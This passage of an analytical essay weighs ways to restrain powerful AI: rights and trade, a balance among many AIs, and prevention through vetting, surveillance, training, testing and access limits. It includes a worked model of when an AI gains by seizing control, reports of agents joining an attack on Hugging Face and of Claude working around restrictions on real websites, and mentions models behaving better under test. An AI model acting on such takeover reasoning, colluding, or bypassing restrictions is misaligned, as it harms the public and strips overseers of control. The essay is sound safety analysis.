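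| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, when each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A treaty would not solve the problem, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose instead to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce a deal of that size. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. The AI would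 also have property and future business to lose, so courts could punish it for smaller offences.

The figure of 1,667 assumes that a deal in the distant future is worth as much as a deal today. If later deals are worth less, no number of them may be enough, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general just mean more deals were needed. If each deal is worth δ times as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 3 / (1 − δ), which is only 300 when δ is 0.99. The total exceeds the 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Even an agent that discounted the future by about 20 per cent a year would meet this condition if it made a deal every day, but hardly any agent would if it made one every year. The payoffs are invented, but peace in this model requires the gains from trade to build up quickly compared with what an attacker could seize.

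People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could keep its value even if AIs did everything better. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her own tax return in half an hour, but she still gains by paying an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people do not need those chips to live. But if it was short of energy, which people do need, it might do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. Human labour might therefore protect us from a highly capable AI with plenty of electricity but not from a less capable one without enough.

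Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. They also cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. This is encouraging, but these groups also had a good deal of conflict, and survived it.

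Salib and Goldstein do not expect rights to restrain an AI that could overpower humanity with almost no risk or loss to itself. They recognise that a weaker AI might use its earnings to become that strong. They would bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and would give them no right to copy themselves freely. These rules help only if people can detect violations while still strong enough to respond.

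*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI should have an irrevocable right to own its weights and the computers it needs to exist. The paper itself raises the question of why such an AI would not quietly prepare to take over. The right would also stop a developer from withdrawing a misaligned model. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests a compromise in which people could temporarily shut down an AI if they followed due process. It compares this to bringing in a cooperative suspect, which most security professionals would find easier than defusing a minefield. The comparison is fair if the AI cooperates, but an AI with something serious to hide might not.

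### When winning ends the game

Thompson expects patience to make a powerful AI gentler. Patience can have the opposite effect if a successful attack would remove every future threat to the AI. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, describes an AI that earns r in each step while it runs, but faces a chance p in each step that people will shut it down for good. If it cooperates, it can expect a total of

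r / (1 − δ(1 − p))

If it takes control, it pays a one-off cost C and earns nothing in the first step. After that it runs forever with no risk of shutdown, which is worth

δr / (1 − δ) − C

With a δ of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, cooperation is worth about 50r and taking control is worth 99r − C. The AI therefore gains by taking control unless C is more than about 49r, which is what it earns in 49 steps. With a δ of 0.5, cooperation is worth about 2r and taking control is worth at most r, so the short-sighted AI leaves people in charge.

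Some safety researchers have proposed building short-sighted AIs for this reason, but Thompson warns that the plan could backfire. Both models are internally consistent, but they assume different consequences of the AI's offence. In Thompson's games, robbing people lowers the AI's later income because they flee or stop producing, whereas in Saklakov's model, overthrowing them makes its later income safer.

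Researchers have found similar incentives in conflicts between humans. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argue in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that war can bring compounding rewards when a victory today gives the winner a lasting advantage. McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested a related theory in a laboratory for *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* and found that open conflict became more likely as the future became more important. Patience favoured cooperation in the public goods game, but no player there could eliminate the others.

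Salib and Goldstein reply that war is wasteful. If it would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect only 40 per cent of the original total, less than the half it would get from an equal split. But after an equal split either side could still attack later, whereas the winner of a war may never have to bargain again. Even with AI rights in place, their model has two stable outcomes, lasting trade and mutual attack, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein want people to grant the rights early, partly to show AIs that humans intend to trade.

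### A balance among many AIs

Saklakov assumes that an attempt to take control would succeed. If many AIs had similar power, an attacker would have to defeat or deceive the others as well as humans, and the other AIs would have their own reasons to resist. If failure meant permanent shutdown, Saklakov's far-sighted AI would need about a 51 per cent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside. A few capable rivals might easily push its chances below that. Restraint by rivals is the best answer that supporters of law and trade have to the problem of a single decisive act, and it resembles Leibo and colleagues' proposal to spread authority over many centres. The July attack gives it a little support, since Hugging Face used open-source AI models to help contain OpenAI's agents.

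A balance of power protects much better against an AI that wants to rule than against one that might cause a catastrophe. Rival AIs can stop any one of them from seizing power, but each could still cause a catastrophe, and every additional AI adds to that risk. If a single AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing one, the risk over a century would be about 10 per cent. With ten such AIs acting independently, it would be about 63 per cent.

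An AI that calculated carefully would rarely choose to destroy a world it depended on, but it might still do so by mistake. One AI might try to take control because it put its chance of success at 80 per cent when it was really 20 per cent, and do enormous damage before it lost. Another might release a pathogen while trying to develop a vaccine. Owning property would give an AI some reason to be careful, but it would still be unable to pay damages for the largest harms. Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on AIs responding rationally to incentives, which they can't do when they fail to notice a danger.

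The balance would also fail if the AIs colluded. In Thompson's model, people would lose their exit and in effect face a single ruler. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating copies of one model with identical goals as one decision-maker. AI researchers disagree about how likely more varied systems are to collude. Some think collusion would be fragile under conditions that developers could easily arrange, especially in large groups of AIs with separate tasks. Others doubt that developers could divide the work this way without losing the most useful abilities or making one of the AIs dangerous.

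Supporters of a balance of power can answer that rival AIs would also watch for accidents and reckless plans, since they would suffer from a catastrophe too. If they could spot a dangerous experiment and stop it in time, having more AIs might reduce the total risk. But they would then be protecting society by preventing the act, as premise 4 requires. Law and trade would give them a reason to do this, and might reduce the need for a government to do it.

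Researchers could test parts of this now by giving AIs from different developers the chance to join, ignore or report a plot against people, and varying the rewards for each choice. If most reported it even when joining looked safe and profitable, Grace's first safeguard would be much more credible. If AIs from rival companies joined as readily as OpenAI's agents did in July, a balance among them would offer little protection. Researchers could also measure how often AI defenders stop an AI attacker before it does serious damage, and whether the defenders do better when they run on a different model from the attacker's.

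It would also help to know whether the leading developer's advantage was growing, which would threaten the balance of power, and whether AI-run businesses still paid for human work after AIs could do it better. Falling demand for that work would undermine the case for trade as a restraint. Researchers would find it hardest to observe how an AI would act if it were sure that one successful move would leave nobody able to punish it. They can simulate that situation, but an AI that recognised the simulation would know that they could still punish it afterwards.

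## Stopping the act in advance, and what that costs

Drunk drivers commit an offence even if they hit no one, and restaurants have to pass hygiene inspections even if no customer has ever fallen ill. The more harm one person could do at once, the more a society tends to rely on rules like these. A cyclist needs no licence, a bus driver needs a special one, and Americans who handle nuclear weapons must let officials look at their medical records and credit reports.

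So societies already practice the prevention in advance that premise 4 requires. But prevention sometimes fails, and much of its burden falls on people who would never have harmed anyone.

### Safety rules and damages

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a journal published in 1984, compares two ways to control a dangerous activity. Under liability, people may do as they like but must pay for any harm. Under regulation, the state tells them in advance which precautions to take. Four considerations help to decide between them:

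- **Knowledge.** A company often understands its own work better than a regulator does, which favours liability. If the regulator understands the danger better, safety rules have the advantage.
- **Ability to pay.** Liability works badly on a judgment-proof company, which cannot pay for all the harm it might do.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Liability also works badly if victims cannot trace the harm or do not sue.
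- **Administrative costs.** Inspectors have to check everyone, while courts get involved only after an accident, so liability is often cheaper to run.

When the harm could ruin a society, the second and third considerations weigh heavily in favour of safety rules, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be nobody left to sue. But the regulator may still know too little, and inspections cost money.

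In the earlier example, a company's $2 million precaution would prevent $100 million of expected damage. Now suppose there are 1,000 similar companies, only ten of them are dangerous, and the regulator cannot tell which. Making all 1,000 buy the precaution would cost $2 billion and prevent only $1 billion of expected damage. A regulator that could identify the ten would get the same protection for $20 million.

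In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that societies generally do best to use both.

Safety rules still need sanctions, but they attach them to an earlier and smaller offence. Suppose the boat has a rule against carrying hammers. If the other passengers find one in somebody's bag, the boat is still afloat, and they can take the hammer away even from someone who doesn't fear punishment, provided they are strong enough. They also need a chance to find it. The rule would be useless if a passenger could sink the boat with something everyone carries, just as no police force could confiscate all the glass in Bostrom's world of easy nukes.

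### Vetting and the two-person rule

The United States has several safeguards to keep any one person from setting off a nuclear weapon. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), commanders must keep the number of sensitive positions to a minimum and fill them only with people who have shown they are reliable. Supervisors continue to observe them, and officials may review their medical, police and employment records. Everyone in the programme has to report anything about themselves or a colleague that might affect reliability. An official can suspend someone who is under stress or taking strong medicine without accusing them of anything. If someone loses their certification, an official can ask to have it restored once the reason for removing it no longer applies.

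Many stages of nuclear work require at least two people to be present, even if everyone involved has passed these checks. Launching from a missile silo requires two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes safeguards for the weapons themselves. Many warheads need a code before they can arm, which delays anyone who tries to use one without authority, and the military may store critical parts separately until an order arrives.

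A second key can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose one vetted officer in 10,000 would launch a missile without orders. If commanders pair officers at random, and one officer's willingness has nothing to do with the other's, both would be willing in only one pair in 100 million. The protection is weaker if one officer can threaten or persuade the other. If the key-holders were two copies of one AI model, the risk would stay near one in 10,000, because a flaw that made one copy willing would probably make the other willing too.

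This system burdens relatively few people. They give up some privacy, which they agree to as a condition of the work. Someone the officials wrongly reject loses a posting but stays free.

### The Germanwings crash

Airline pilots can kill everyone on their aircraft, though they cannot destroy a country. On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French accident investigators' report, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The captain left the cockpit, and within half a minute the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the door locked while people outside rang, knocked and finally struck it hard. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board,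 including the co-pilot.

No court could punish the co-pilot afterwards, and the threat of prison does not deter someone who has decided to die. The threat of a smaller loss, that of his medical certificate, may even have made matters worse. He had suffered from severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and the certificate would become invalid if the depression returned. From December 2014 he saw several doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment.

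Pilots have a duty to report such changes in their health. The co-pilot did not, and the investigators think he probably feared losing his right to fly, which would have cost him about €60,000 as well as his income. His doctors did not report him either. Under German law, doctors who broke confidentiality faced up to a year in prison, and they had no clear guidance on when public safety came first.

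Some countries, including Australia and Canada, already allowed pilots to fly while taking certain antidepressants under close medical supervision. The BEA thought this could make pilots more willing to admit they were depressed. Vetting that relies on self-reporting works badly if people expect honesty to end their careers.

The locked cockpit door was also a preventive measure. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators required doors that could resist forced entry because they assumed the danger would come from the cabin. The investigators said that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

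Three days after the crash, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent precautions. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would usually step in. This is a much weaker safeguard than a second launch key, because a missile crew cannot launch unless both officers act, while a pilot can still fly into the ground with a flight attendant in the next seat. The attendant can open the door for the other pilot, and the investigators thought that another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's thinking. But they knew from earlier cases that suicide was possible even with both pilots in the cockpit.

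Many pilots disliked the recommendation. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports on a sample of 268 replies, chosen so that individual pilots would not dominate the results. In that sample, 81 respondents found the measure effective and appropriate and 165 did not. That July, the agency told airlines to assess the risks and decide for themselves.

German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) reports that they argued opening the door more often would help attackers get in, and that there had been 1,074 hijackings since 1931 but only four pilot suicides. That comparison ignores how many people died in each case, and that aircraft did not have reinforced doors for most of those years. Australia let its airlines choose in 2018. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *CASA Tells Airlines to Decide Future of “Two in the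 Cockpit” Practice*, airlines there had concluded that the second person might distract the pilot or touch a switch by accident, and would have less time to look after passengers.

In February 2024 the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight to Seville had a seizure while alone in the cockpit. The plane was carrying 205 people, according to BAAI's *Single Pilot Operations?*, a Maltese government page. AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025) reports that the plane flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with nobody supervising it, and that Spanish investigators stressed the benefit of having a second person in the cockpit.

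EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restored the two-person cockpit as the preferred approach, though still not a requirement. Experience in the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that used the practice voluntarily, suggested that its risks did not outweigh its benefits. The agency took eleven years to return to its first advice about a fairly simple precaution. Pilots so rarely crash on purpose that it was hard to measure whether the practice prevented such crashes, and the case for restoring it rested largely on the danger of a lone pilot falling ill.

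### Ten thousand false alarms

Airlines could also try to identify dangerous pilots before they fly. Most of the specialists the French investigators consulted opposed extensive psychiatric testing of every pilot. Nobody can predict when a sudden psychosis will begin, and a patient can hide the symptoms of a longer illness. Testing everyone would also ground healthy pilots while they waited for pointless checks. The investigators thought closer checks on pilots with a known history of mental illness would be more useful.

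Anyone searching for a very rare offender faces a similar problem. Suppose one person in a population of a million is planning a mass attack, and a test gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, both for attackers and for innocent people. If the authorities test everyone, they will almost certainly flag the attacker. They will also flag 1 per cent of the other 999,999, or about 10,000 innocent people. Each person they flag has about a one-in-10,000 chance of being the attacker.

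A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave about 100 innocent people under suspicion. A third would leave about one, and all three tests would still flag the attacker 97 per cent of the time. But real tests are seldom independent. Someone flagged by one test for angry letters and odd hobbies will probably be flagged by the next for the same reasons.

Suppose the authorities detain everyone the first test flags. If the attacker would have killed ten people, the authorities imprison about 1,000 innocent people for each life they save, which hardly anyone would accept. If the attacker would have killed a million, they save about 100 lives for each innocent person they imprison. This is why preventive detention can seem outrageous for stopping ordinary crime but reasonable for stopping a catastrophe.

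The result depends heavily on how common attackers are. If one person in a billion were an attacker, instead of one in a million, the same policy would save only one life for every ten innocent prisoners. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth. Many people would object whatever the figures, because they believe that a person who has done nothing has a right not to go to prison.

Bostrom mentions a policy of jailing anyone who, on the basis of some unreliable indicators, seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. In the example above, a test could justify that much suspicion only if it flagged no more than about 100 innocent people in a million, a hundredth as many as the 99 per cent test flags.

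The harm from false alarms also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Ten thousand people wrongly visited by a police officer suffer far less than ten thousand wrongly imprisoned. A visit may be enough if the police can keep watching, and Bostrom's best-known proposal is an extreme version of that approach.

### A camera around every neck

In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" scheme, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, a human officer looks at the video and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. He thinks it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

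If the software raised one false alarm per person every ten years, officers around the world would have to check more than two million a day. They could probably dismiss most of them with a glance at a screen, so a false alarm would harm an innocent person much less than detention would. But the system would require everyone to live on camera.

Bostrom argues that if the vulnerable world hypothesis might be true, that is one reason to strengthen surveillance, but he leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it. He names several. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to find people with unpopular beliefs. People who knew that everything they said was on record might become bland and cautious. He also worries that if fanatics ever captured a world government, they might never let anyone try an alternative.

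The system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building it early and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on. As a safeguard, he suggests that the system should work only with the permission of several independent parties.

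His argument supports stopping only acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. That limit would not have protected a heretic in a devout medieval town, and Durkheim thought heretics had helped prepare the way for freedom of thought. Whatever limit the argument sets, people who can use cameras to find bomb-makers can also use them to find heretics.

The people running such a system could cause a catastrophe themselves, by imposing a tyranny that nobody else was strong enough to end. Suppose a society faces a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe over the next century, and surveillance would cut this to 1 per cent. Suppose also that the overseers have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of setting up a permanent tyranny, which is about 9.5 per cent over the century. The combined risk is then about 10.4 per cent, slightly higher than if the society had done nothing. The overseers would have to be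 more trustworthy than this for the scheme to be worthwhile, even before counting its other harms. If Ćirković is right that heavy surveillance creates new enemies, it would also reduce the original risk by less.

Some of Bostrom's critics would rather invest in vaccines, protective equipment and drugs, which can protect people whoever the attacker is. A defender of Bostrom can answer that the surveillance scheme is for dangers against which no such protection would be ready in time. The critics also doubt that a government with total surveillance would use it mainly to prevent catastrophes, since it could stay rich and powerful without preventing them.

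Bostrom also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and closer tracking of important materials. Governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anybody buy a machine that does it. These measures protect only against dangers somebody has foreseen, but they involve watching thousands of people instead of billions.

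### Prevention applied to AI

Developers can try to prevent an AI system from doing harm by training it to have acceptable aims, testing it before release, limiting its access to the outside world, and releasing it in stages.

The first method is training, and nothing quite like it exists for adult humans. A court can order an offender to attend a course, but it cannot rewrite the offender's character. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a temptation oneself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to act. Training directly on cases that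 resembled the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

Other work at the company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some training evidently carries over to new situations, but developers cannot count on it. This is a serious weakness because a model's first real opportunity to cause a catastrophe may be unlike anything in its training.

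Testing might reveal what training missed. False alarms are a much smaller problem here than in a search for human attackers, because developers test a few models instead of millions of people. If one model in 20 were dangerous and a test were 99 per cent accurate, about 84 per cent of the models it flagged would be dangerous.

Tests can still miss a dangerous model. If a flaw appears in one task in a million, a developer who runs 100,000 test tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

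Limits on access can help when training and testing have failed. A model with no connection to the internet cannot attack a website, whatever its aims are. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

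Anthropic tightened this limit only after Claude had gone too far, so Anthropic was still learning by trial and error. It could learn this way because the harm was small. The restriction may also make tests less informative, because a model may behave differently offline than it will once customers connect it to the live internet.

Staged release deliberately uses trial and error. The developer first offers a model to a small group, watches for problems and then admits more users. Suppose a flaw shows up in one request in a million and the first users make 100,000 requests a day. The flaw then has about a 50 per cent chance of appearing within a week and 95 per cent within a month. If it does only minor harm at that stage, the developer can correct it before millions of people use the model.

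Staged release, like the graduated sanctions of small communities, fails if the first offence is a catastrophe. It also fails if the model behaves well only until it has wider access, and a release is hard to reverse once the developer has published the weights.

### Restricting software and detaining people

Police who detain an innocent person take away part of that person's life. A developer who wrongly holds back a safe model can still release it later, and as far as anyone knows the model has lost nothing by waiting. Detention also treats people as guilty of something they might still have decided not to do. Most legal systems give people, but not software, a strong claim against this. Developers can therefore reasonably restrict an AI model on much weaker evidence than a court would need to imprison a person.

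These restrictions can still leave a patient waiting longer for a treatment the model could have helped find, or a small company unable to defend itself against attackers with better software. A ban on publishing weights limits what researchers may share. If a developer restricts a dangerous ability to trusted users, somebody has to vet those users, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

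AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. Shutting one down or retraining it would then be harder to justify, and much harder if people adopted the proposal that AIs should own their weights.

Letting very few people control the most capable systems is also dangerous. If a government allowed only one company to run them, accidents or theft could happen in fewer places, but that company or government might gain enough power to overwhelm everyone else. The Panopticon would be similarly risky even with honest officials, because its software would monitor almost everything people did and select whom the officers should examine. A flaw in that software could do far more harm than a flaw in an ordinary chatbot.

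### Training AIs to obey the law

Developers who want an AI system to have acceptable aims must first decide what is acceptable. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes that they start with the law. Other writers have mostly treated law as a way to penalise AI systems that behave badly. Boeglin wants it also to give AI systems a model of good conduct to learn from.

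In his example, a user asks an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a day when a famous motor race has pushed the price up to $1,000. The law's long-standing rules for agents who act for other people would require the assistant to serve the user's interests, and not to choose a worse room because its developer would earn a higher commission. Criminal law would forbid it to blackmail the hotelier or hack the booking system to get a lower rate, even if the user would not mind.

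Boeglin argues that law is workable, legitimate and easy for machines to learn, because statutes and court decisions already exist in writing. Relying on law also means a company doesn't have to choose values for everyone else.

An AI that obeyed the law for its own sake would behave the same way whether or not anyone survived to enforce it, unlike Nerantzi and Sartor's trading agent, which weighs up penalties. It could also have aims that people disliked and still do little damage, like the dishonest cashier under the camera, except that it would not need to be watched.

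Boeglin also considers the objections that law is flawed, incomplete, burdensome and centred on humans. A new technology may become dangerous before any legislature has heard of it. If a government made it a crime to hide from the Panopticon, a law-abiding AI might help hunt down those who tried.

These gaps matter less for the worst acts, because mass murder is already illegal almost everywhere. The harder problem is getting a model to follow its training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents recognised that their attack on Hugging Face was unethical but took part anyway. A model therefore needs to be taught what the law forbids and also to obey it when breaking it would help with its task, including in situations its developers never thought to test.
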